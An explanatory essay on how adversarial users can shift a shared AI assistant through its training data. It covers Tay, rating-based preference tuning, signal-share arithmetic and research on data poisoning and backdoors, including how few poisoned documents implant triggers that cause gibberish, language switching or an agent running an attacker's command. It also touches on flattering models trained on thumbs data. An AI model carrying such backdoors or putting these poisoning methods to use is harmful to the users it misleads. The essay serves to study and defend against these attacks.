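# How a Minority of Adversarial Users Can Shift an AI Assistant's Behaviour for Everyone

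## How users change a shared assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT serves millions of people from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. After release, the operator (the company that trains or runs the assistant) can keep adjusting the weights with data from users, such as their conversations and ratings. Any change reaches everybody, so a small group that pushes for harmful answers and rewards them may alter the answers other people receive. Writers on the subject usually cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

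Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated a young American woman and was supposed to improve at conversation by talking to people. Within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. The company's explanations did not quite agree. One statement, which The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reproduced, pointed to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which describes misuse of a feature. A day later Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, which he did not name.

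Users probably got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive tweets by using the phrase "repeat after me", which made it repeat whatever followed. The Verge searched through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. Copying involves no learning, so a bot that never updated itself would have done the same.

The remaining tweets are harder to explain. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, without any instruction to repeat, that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". According to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users' messages served as training data, the offensive ones skewed that data, and Tay then repeated the language to innocent users. A later history in the AI Incident Database gives the same account, with the Gervais reply as its example. That reply is weak evidence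 of learning from users, though, because Microsoft had built Tay from public data before trolls began messaging it, and a text generator that combines names and ideas from the web can produce such a sentence without users teaching it. A later security post from Microsoft calls Tay an early example of data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data to change what a model learns, but the mechanism it describes is the "repeat after me" trick. Copying explains much of the worst output, and learning may explain some of the rest, but the public evidence does not show how much.

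### How ratings become behaviour

Current assistants mostly learn in separate training runs, not message by message, and users can affect some stages of that training more easily than others. The example used throughout is a user who asks whether it is safe to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. It is unsafe because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the operator runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. After this stage, the model might follow the bleach question with a correct warning, a bad tip like those found on forums, or another question about cleaning, since all of these occur in text. The operator then narrows this range through supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on requests paired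 with good answers, such as the bleach question followed by a short warning.

Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, the model produces two answers to a request, a person picks one, and the operator uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people rate highly. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted odds:

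P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the warning about chlorine scores 2 and the answer "yes, it cleans better" scores 0, the reward model predicts that people will choose the warning roughly 88% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the operator adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT starts as a pretrained base model, then goes through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It adds that OpenAI combines several reward signals, and that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the result.

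Preference tuning is training that makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It does not need a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the operator trains the assistant directly on the rated pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer in each pair and lowering that of the rejected one. A pair gets more weight when the model's current ranking of the two answers disagrees with the rating. If earlier training has led the model to favour the chlorine warning by a margin of 2 on its internal scale, a further pair that prefers the warning gets a weight of about 0.12, and a pair that prefers the bad tip gets about 0.88. This weighting corrects mistakes quickly when raters are honest. It also means that one dishonest rating, given to steer training regardless of what the rater thinks of the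 answer, can carry about seven times the weight of one honest rating on the same question. Honest raters may be far more numerous, however.

Most chat products show one answer at a time with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, so pairs of answers to compare are scarce. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *KTO* how to train on ratings of single answers. A thumbs-up on the chlorine warning makes the model more likely to give it, and a thumbs-down on the bad tip makes the model less likely to repeat it. KTO measures each change against how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point, and the operator can weight good and bad ratings differently. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend this kind of data because it is abundant, cheap and fast to collect,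 but anyone with an account can supply it.

### What counts as a shift

A language model does not store one answer per request. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each reply is a draw from that distribution. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why the proportions matter: a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its replies. Aggregate behaviour extends this to the whole service. It is how often the assistant gives each kind of answer across all its users and requests:

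share of answers of kind k = Σ over requests x of (how common x is) × (probability of a k answer to x)

Very different changes in an assistant's behaviour can produce nearly the same total number of harmful answers. An assistant that handles a million requests a day and gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of them gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. If training on user data doubles the rate for every kind of request, the total rises to 2,000 and every user's risk rises slightly, to 0.2%. If instead the rate rises only for questions about household chemicals, which make up 1% of requests, and goes from 0.1% to 10%, the total is 1,990. People who ask about household chemicals then face a hundred times the old risk, while the risk for everyone else stays the same.

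A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of letters. Suppose an assistant normally gives 1,000 harmful answers per million requests. If ten of those requests contain the trigger and all ten get harmful answers, the total rises to about 1,010, well within ordinary daily variation. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found several kinds of attack in the literature. Some attackers select a whole subject, such as every text about political issues. Others insert a fixed trigger, such as the letters "cf". Attackers can also make the bad behaviour appear without a trigger when the model is in use, so that it affects ordinary users making unaltered requests.

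### Who counts as an adversarial user

An adversarial user tries to make the assistant produce, or learn to produce, harmful output. Three other kinds of people can leave behind similar data.

A gameable user has no ill intent but can be led to rate a harmful answer highly. For example, someone who wants to mix bleach and vinegar may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that says the mixture cleans better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that users rated conversations favourably even when those conversations could have weakened their own judgement or control. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the data could not show how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the study does not establish that the harmful part was what pleased them.

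Dissenters disagree with the operator about what a good answer is. A professional cleaner who thinks the assistant warns too much, for example, may sincerely mark down every warning. Curious testers ask for something forbidden to find out whether the assistant will refuse, and a refusal satisfies them. If they keep pushing because they want the forbidden answer itself, they have become adversarial. Dissenters are harder to tell apart from adversaries, because that depends on someone's standard of harm, in practice usually the operator's. People who disagree about that standard will also disagree about which users are adversaries.

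A harder case is the person who demands a harmful answer and sincerely likes it. For example, a user might argue past several refusals to get threatening messages to send to a former partner, then give the messages a thumbs-up. This user is adversarial because they deliberately sought harmful output, but the rating is honest because they liked the answer, and they may never have thought about training. A filter that looks only for insincere ratings would miss it.

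*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of real chats. In WildChat, people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and in LMSYS, they came to compare models. In both collections, the requests that led users to praise the model were slightly more toxic than requests drawn at random. Reading examples by hand, the researchers saw that users tended to praise the model when it did not refuse an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get round the model's rules, with the user offering encouragement so that the model would carry on. These users wanted to influence the next reply, not the next training run, but a system that collects praise as a training signal would still count it. The differences in toxicity were small, and the automatic labeller that sorted the feedback matched human labels only 55 to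 60% of the time when choosing between positive, negative and none. The logs therefore show that the pattern exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Three routes into the weights

Users can change a shared assistant most directly through the text of their conversations. The operator adds transcripts to the training data, and the model learns to produce similar text. MITRE ATLAS explains Tay's behaviour this way. A group that wants to use this method has to write the material itself and get it past any filtering the operator applies.

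Explicit ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes and choices between two answers, and they feed the preference tuning described above. OpenAI used thumbs data as an extra reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. An attacker who uses ratings doesn't need to write any training text, because the model generates the bad answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a user who prompts the model to give either a realistic answer or a planted one, and upvotes the planted one whenever it appears. Such attacks planted false facts and led models to write insecure code, although the attacker could only prompt and rate.

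Implicit signals are behaviour that the operator treats as a rating, such as keeping an edit, continuing to chat or sending an annoyed reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that a production chatbot system uses to predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The developers chose not to optimize for either prediction directly. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, for instance, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained on that signal would learn to flatter. The developers instead used the predictions as additional scores for ranking candidate answers, where the signals still have some influence, but a weaker one.

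*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model on the user's next message, with no rating. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. The method adds the complaint to the model's context and measures how the probability of each token in the original answer changes. Training then reinforces "YES", which has become more likely, and suppresses the surplus words, which have become less likely. After training on about 14,000 real conversations, the models generally followed instructions somewhat better. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on a standard instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The paper also shows that, under idealized assumptions, the method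 optimizes for whatever the user in the conversation wants. This is useful when the user wants a one-word answer, but if the next message is "stop warning me and just tell me", training would presumably suppress the warning in the same way.

Unlike all of these, a jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a prompt that gets an assistant to break its rules within a conversation, so the next user to ask the same question gets the reply they would have got anyway. Fendley and colleagues make the same distinction, counting an attack as poisoning only if it targets training or fine-tuning. Tay's "repeat after me" tweets count as jailbreaks, and other people saw the results only because Tay posted its replies in public. A jailbreak can still affect other users if the operator later trains the shared model on the conversation and the thumbs-up the attacker gave it.

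## From a share of users to a share of the training signal

If 1% of an assistant's users are adversarial, their share of what the model learns may be far above or below 1%. They may send more messages or rate more answers than other users, and the operator may keep more or fewer of their conversations for training.

A group's share of users can differ considerably from its share of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone who shows such signs in one message out of a hundred still counts as one user but adds only one message to the message count. These people are in distress, not adversarial, but the same gap would appear for people who misuse an assistant occasionally. A group that does little else but misuse it would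 have a larger share of messages than of users.

Selecting conversations for training can change a group's share again. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 3.20 million public conversations between people and GPT models, then removed duplicates, conversations already included from another collection, non-English conversations, and queries that many people had repeated. That left 247,830 conversations, about 8%. If a group had written 1% of the original conversations, all in English and all worded differently, it would have made up about 13% of the remainder. A group that pasted the same prompt thousands of times would have almost disappeared.

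### The signal share

The signal share is the part of the training signal that comes from a given group of users. For ratings it depends on three numbers: e, the adversarial share of users; a, the share of answers that adversarial users rate; and h, the share that everyone else rates. Suppose N users receive m answers each. The adversarial users then leave e·N·m·a ratings and the others leave (1 − e)·N·m·h. N and m cancel, so the adversarial users' signal share is

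s = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·h)

Suppose a service has a million users who each receive ten answers a week, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, are adversarial. Suppose the others rate 0.1% of their answers, which is about how often users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on a message, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The 999,000 ordinary users then leave about 9,990 ratings a week. If the adversarial users rate every answer, they leave 10,000 ratings, about 50% of the training signal. If they rate one answer in ten, they leave 1,000, or about 9%. Their share of the signal falls to 0.1%, the same as their share of users, only if they rate as rarely as everyone else.

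Adversarial users gain this influence because most other people never rate anything, so it shrinks when ordinary users give more feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that, in the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, such as a correction or a rephrased request. If h were 50%, adversarial users who reacted to every answer would have a signal share of only 0.2%. However, most of the feedback was negative and praise was rare, so an operator that trains only on praise would again have a small h.

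The formula assumes that every rating has the same weight in training. It also treats every rating from an adversarial user as part of the attack, although some of these people will rate ordinary answers honestly. Ratings from paid annotators add to the honest side. In the example above, 9,990 such ratings would lower the adversarial share from 50% to about a third.

### Extra accounts, upsampling and rare topics

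One person can hold many accounts. If each of the 1,000 adversarial users opens ten, and each account is as active as an ordinary user's, their ratings rise from 1,000 to 10,000 even though they still rate only one answer in ten. Their share of the signal rises from 9% to 50%. Sending ten times as many messages from one account would have the same effect, but an operator can more easily notice and limit a single busy account.

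Some organisations already run this many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller managed over 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and hid the laboratories' requests among traffic from unrelated customers. On a service with 20 million users, that one business would control 0.1% of accounts, the same share as in the example. The laboratories wanted to copy Claude's abilities and had no evident interest in changing its behaviour, so the case shows how many accounts an attacker can run, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone uses them to influence training.

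Upsampling means giving a rare kind of example a larger share of the training data than it has in real use. Han and colleagues built a set of a million examples for their reward model and raised the share with a heart from about 0.1% to 10%, since a model trained on almost no positive examples has little to learn from. Suppose that half of all hearts came from adversarial users. Upsampling would leave their share of the hearts at half, but it would raise their share of the examples a hundredfold, from about 0.05% to 5%, or 50,000 of the million.

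Rare topics help a small group most, because few honest ratings compete with its own. If questions about household chemicals make up a fraction q of ordinary requests, and the adversarial users ask about nothing else, their signal share within the topic is

e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·q·h)

When q is 1% and adversarial users rate one answer in ten, they supply about 91% of the ratings on household chemicals, though still 9% of all ratings. A much smaller group can also matter. If ten people among the million each received ten answers a week and rated one, they would leave ten ratings a week. Ordinary users would leave about a hundred on household chemicals, so the ten people would supply 9% of the ratings on that topic and only 0.1% of all ratings.

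### How common adversarial use is

Nobody has published a good estimate of e for a large assistant. The available figures are counts of flagged messages, refused queries or banned accounts, and none of these converts neatly into a number of adversarial users.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as toxic, with rates from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. A second detector, Detoxify, flagged 4.1% overall. The paper cites rates from OpenAI's tool of 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS, the two older collections described earlier. These rates are an imperfect measure of adversarial use, because a toxic message may come from a novelist writing an angry scene, and a request for help with a crime may be polite. People also choose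 which chats to share, and they probably leave out some of the worst.

WildChat has the opposite bias. Its chatbot was free and required no login, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. The paper also cites evidence that heavy users dominate the collection. The toxic share depends, too, on whether one counts conversations or messages. The 3.20 million conversations in the user-simulator study came from a larger WildChat release, from which its publishers had removed another 1.54 million as toxic. That is about a third of all conversations in the release, compared with the 6% of user messages that Yan and colleagues cite. Meta's BlenderBot 3, an earlier public chatbot, had a similar problem. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that paid reviewers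 judged 31% of users' messages in a sample to be of poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate.

Operators' own figures cover ordinary traffic, but they are an imprecise measure of how many queries are attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter against jailbreaks that Anthropic tried on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A quick first check sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a more careful one, and the system as a whole refused 0.05% of queries. The first rate is about a hundred times the second because the first check is designed to use little compute and flag too much. Even the 0.05% includes harmless queries refused by mistake and leaves out attacks that got past the filter.

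Ban figures count accounts, so they are closer to a count of users. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Two later updates gave 1.45 million for the second half of that year (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of accounts, so outsiders can't turn these counts into a rate. The 2025 update lists only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, while both 2026 updates also list breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, so the first count may not be comparable with the other two. The eightfold rise between the two 2026 updates may reflect better detection, more users or large networks of fake accounts, as well as more misuse.

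Most flagged conversations can turn out to be innocent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which Anthropic used a model to search contractors' chats for dangerous biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not ordinary users, but false alarms are a general problem when the target is rare, as OpenAI notes about its own figures on distress. Suppose a filter catches 99% of adversarial users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On the service with a million users, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 adversarial users and 9,990 ordinary ones. An operator that counted every flagged user as adversarial would estimate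 their share at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

The 0.1% in the examples is therefore an assumption. The published data do not rule out a figure ten times higher or lower, and the true figure surely differs between a paid coding tool and a free chatbot without a login.

### How much bad data an estimate can take

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are bad. Its standard description of the problem is the contamination model:

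observed data = (1 − α) × honest data + α × arbitrary data

Here α is the contaminated share of the data, and an adversary can choose the contaminated data freely. In an assistant trained on ratings, α corresponds to the adversaries' share of the training signal, not their share of users. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate as far as they like.

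Suppose ten users report how many minutes an assistant saved them, and their answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The mean and the median are both 5.5. If the last user reports 1,000 minutes instead of 10, the mean jumps to 104.5 and the median doesn't change. A larger false answer would move the mean further, so a single user can move it as far as they want. If four users claim 1,000 minutes, the median stays within the range of the honest answers. If five do, the median is halfway between an honest answer and 1,000, and they can move it as far as they want by claiming more. The breakdown point, which is the smallest share of false answers that can move a statistic without limit, is therefore one half for the median, while for the mean it is 1 in 10 here and approaches zero as the sample grows.

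The median can move without breaking down. If the four liars would honestly have answered 1, 2, 3 and 4, their lies raise the median from 5.5 to 9.5. An adversary with less than half the data can therefore move the median within the range of honest answers, and can move it further when honest people disagree more. Trimming limits the damage in a similar way by dropping the most extreme values, as does capping each person's weight.

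Thumbs and choices between two answers resemble votes, and nobody can cast a vote of 1,000. The danger is that a group tips the majority. Suppose honest raters choose the chlorine warning over the bad tip with probability p, and adversarial users always choose the tip. The tip wins more than half of all comparisons once

s > 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest raters always prefer the warning, the adversarial users need half the ratings. If honest raters prefer it 88% of the time, they need about 43%, and at 60% they need about 17%. At 55%, just over 9% is enough. Above these thresholds, a reward model that learned each question separately would score the bad tip higher than the warning. Real reward models learn from many questions at once, so ratings on similar questions can help or hinder the adversarial users. Even so, the calculation suggests that they will succeed most easily on questions where honest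 users are already divided.

### Small groups with rare signals

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how much a coordinated group can achieve against a company that trains on its users' data. The paper is mainly concerned with gig workers who want better treatment from a platform, but the mathematics also applies to a hostile group. The company trains a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input. A fraction α of the population forms a collective, and every member adds a chosen signal, such as an unusual character, to their data and changes the label to the one the group wants. The company's training data then fit the contamination model, with the collective's examples as the contaminated part.

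Success, S(α), is the probability that the classifier gives the wanted label to a new input that carries the signal. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. In the simple form that *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives, the theorem states that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

For each input, the best possible classifier picks the label that most of the matching training examples have. The collective can therefore lose only on inputs where ordinary examples outnumber its own, and there are few of these if ordinary people rarely use the signal. With a collective of 0.1% and a signal found in one ordinary example in 10,000, the formula guarantees success at least 90% of the time. If the signal occurs in one ordinary example in 1,000, the guarantee for the same collective falls to 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, a 90% guarantee requires the collective to be about ten times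 as common as its signal is in ordinary data. Bad examples have to outnumber only the honest examples that carry the same signal, so the dilution argument, that a few bad examples cannot matter among many honest ones, fails when the signal is rare.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tagged each résumé with up to ten IT skills. The collective inserted a rare dash after every twentieth word and changed the labels. It reliably controlled the predictions by altering fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5% of the training data. When members could add the dash but not change labels, they had to mark about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the dataset. Even then, they could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but not to the top of it. This weaker strategy worked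 better when the researchers scrambled some of the other labels, because the honest data then provided weaker evidence for a different answer.

The attack in these experiments is a backdoor, so its success rate doesn't measure the effect on ordinary inputs. But in the theory, the signal can also be a whole class of ordinary inputs, provided the class is rare. If one request in a million concerns bleach and vinegar, a collective that supplies one training example in 100,000 meets the condition for 90% success, and it needs no secret trigger. People who ask the question in similar words would then get the planted answer.

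Several of the theorem's assumptions do not match how an assistant is trained and used. The theorem assumes that each person contributes one data point, so a share of users equals a share of the data; for a chatbot, the share of the training signal is the better value for α. It treats the collective as a random sample of the population that follows its plan exactly, whereas adversarial users differ from others in what they ask and may coordinate badly. Members of the collective can set the labels themselves, while a user who only rates answers has to wait for the model to produce the answer they want. The theorem's model chooses a label, whereas an assistant writes text. Finally, the theorem assumes that the company trains the best possible classifier for the data it receives and does not try to remove the collective's examples. The result also holds for a somewhat worse classifier, but with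 a weaker guarantee. In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected how that guarantee depends on the classifier's shortcomings. In their experiments, models with less training were harder for the collective to control.

Later studies have relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) points out that real classifiers seldom behave like the ideal one and that a collective's power depends on the learning algorithm. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups at once, where the outcome depends on their sizes and on how well their aims agree. An analysis in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action, so a large honest user base is not necessarily a protection.

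## Poisoned text in training data

Researchers can test the dilution argument by planting a known number of bad documents in a language model's training text and measuring how the model then behaves. The argument has three premises: honest examples far outnumber bad ones, each example has about the same effect on the model, and honest examples counteract the bad ones. If all three hold, the share of bad examples determines how the model behaves. A model trained on 999 warnings against mixing bleach and vinegar and one recommendation should recommend the mixture about once in a thousand replies.

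Honest examples usually outnumber bad ones in a training set as a whole. Examples have only roughly equal effects, because an example changes the weights more when the model predicts it badly or when the operator has set a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The weakest premise is that honest examples counteract bad ones. As in the theory of collective action, only honest examples that carry the same signal compete with the bad ones. When that signal is a rare trigger, the model can learn both the honest and the bad behaviour, and adding honest documents need not weaken the bad one.

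### How many documents a simple backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

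The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The researchers tested each model by comparing its continuations of ordinary texts with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked almost equally well despite a 22-fold difference in share.

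"Near-constant" is a fair description, but Souly and colleagues measured the threshold coarsely. They tried only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the number needed could have risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing their results.

A second experiment used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on mixtures that were 0.1% to 5% poisoned. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But the examples did not always have equal effect, because the model needed more of them when the researchers packed many into the same training step. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments before it learns the behaviour. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English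 and French models, reports a separate test of language switching. The developers planted 25,600 samples for each of two triggers, and all three models learned both, the larger ones more accurately. That is about a hundred times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, so the test confirms that the attack works but not that so few documents are enough.

Fine-tuning is closer to what happens with user data, since operators usually add conversations and ratings after pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the dataset from about 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples remained the main influence on success. The formula they fitted to the results is

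success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Many other formulas would fit the same points, as the researchers point out, so it is a summary of these runs and not a law. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, needed more poisoned examples but followed the same pattern. For language switching, 50 to 90 examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. In the smallest of these datasets, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

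Clean data did weaken the backdoors when it came after the poisoned data. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Examples that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. About a hundred German questions with English answers cut the success of the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, although none contained the trigger. The content and timing of clean examples therefore matter more than their number.

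### When honest examples strengthen the lesson

Clean examples can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

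The likely explanation is that the original 5,000 lists were ambiguous. Every one contained both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could connect German with either, and it favoured the task. The clean lists showed the same task without German, which left the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

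L is the share of the planted trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, for clean examples of the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to about 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, but stays at about 3% if those examples are unrelated.

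The effect also appeared when the lesson was visible in the text. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its replies to Michael on other subjects. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. Adding general instruction data instead had no such effect.

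This result is evidence that clean examples don't always dilute the effect of poisoned ones, but it probably doesn't apply to a handful of attackers among millions of users. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. When training steps contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the effect again. The experiments also used small language models and tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

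### Why harder behaviours need more

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a trigger. This is harder than making a model produce gibberish, since almost any nonsense counts as gibberish. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, including the poisoned documents. Each model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, as a commercial assistant would. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the malicious command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

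One trigger was a rare string of symbols in a note attached to an unrelated task. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on an average of 10.5% of prompts across three runs, with a range of 3.8% to 20.0%. The researchers then tested lower levels of poison, with only one run at each because of the cost. They also trained some smaller models on smaller training sets. The table gives the main results for the rare string, measured after the clean training. The number of documents in the last row is calculated from the poisoning rate.

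| Model size | Training text | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

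For the largest model, the attack worked far less often at 0.01% and below than at 0.1%. Part of the gap may be chance, because the 0.1% run in the table was the most successful of the three. The low figures would be even lower for a single attempt. At 0.01%, only 0.04% of individual replies contained the command. Still, the model never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably caused even the weak results.

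Neither the number of documents nor the poisoning rate explains these results by itself. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and in five further runs, 250 documents had no effect. The attack was least successful at a poisoning rate of 0.07%, the second-highest in the table. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's results are especially hard to explain by either measure. Its single run with 50,000 documents had a success rate of 20.8%, while three runs with ten times as many documents, at four times the poisoning rate, ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Chance differences between runs are evidently large, and one run per setting is not enough to separate them from the effect of the number or rate of poisoned documents.

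The difficulty of the behaviour explains more. The agent has to reproduce an exact command and web address in a chat format it learns only after the poisoning, while the user is asking for something else. An earlier experiment isolates this factor by giving different behaviours the same dose and the same later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and then trained the models to be helpful and safe chatbots. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived this training and in some models worked on every prompt. It survived even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, which is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive at 0.1%. The models reacted strangely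 to the trigger but were no more likely to give unsafe answers.

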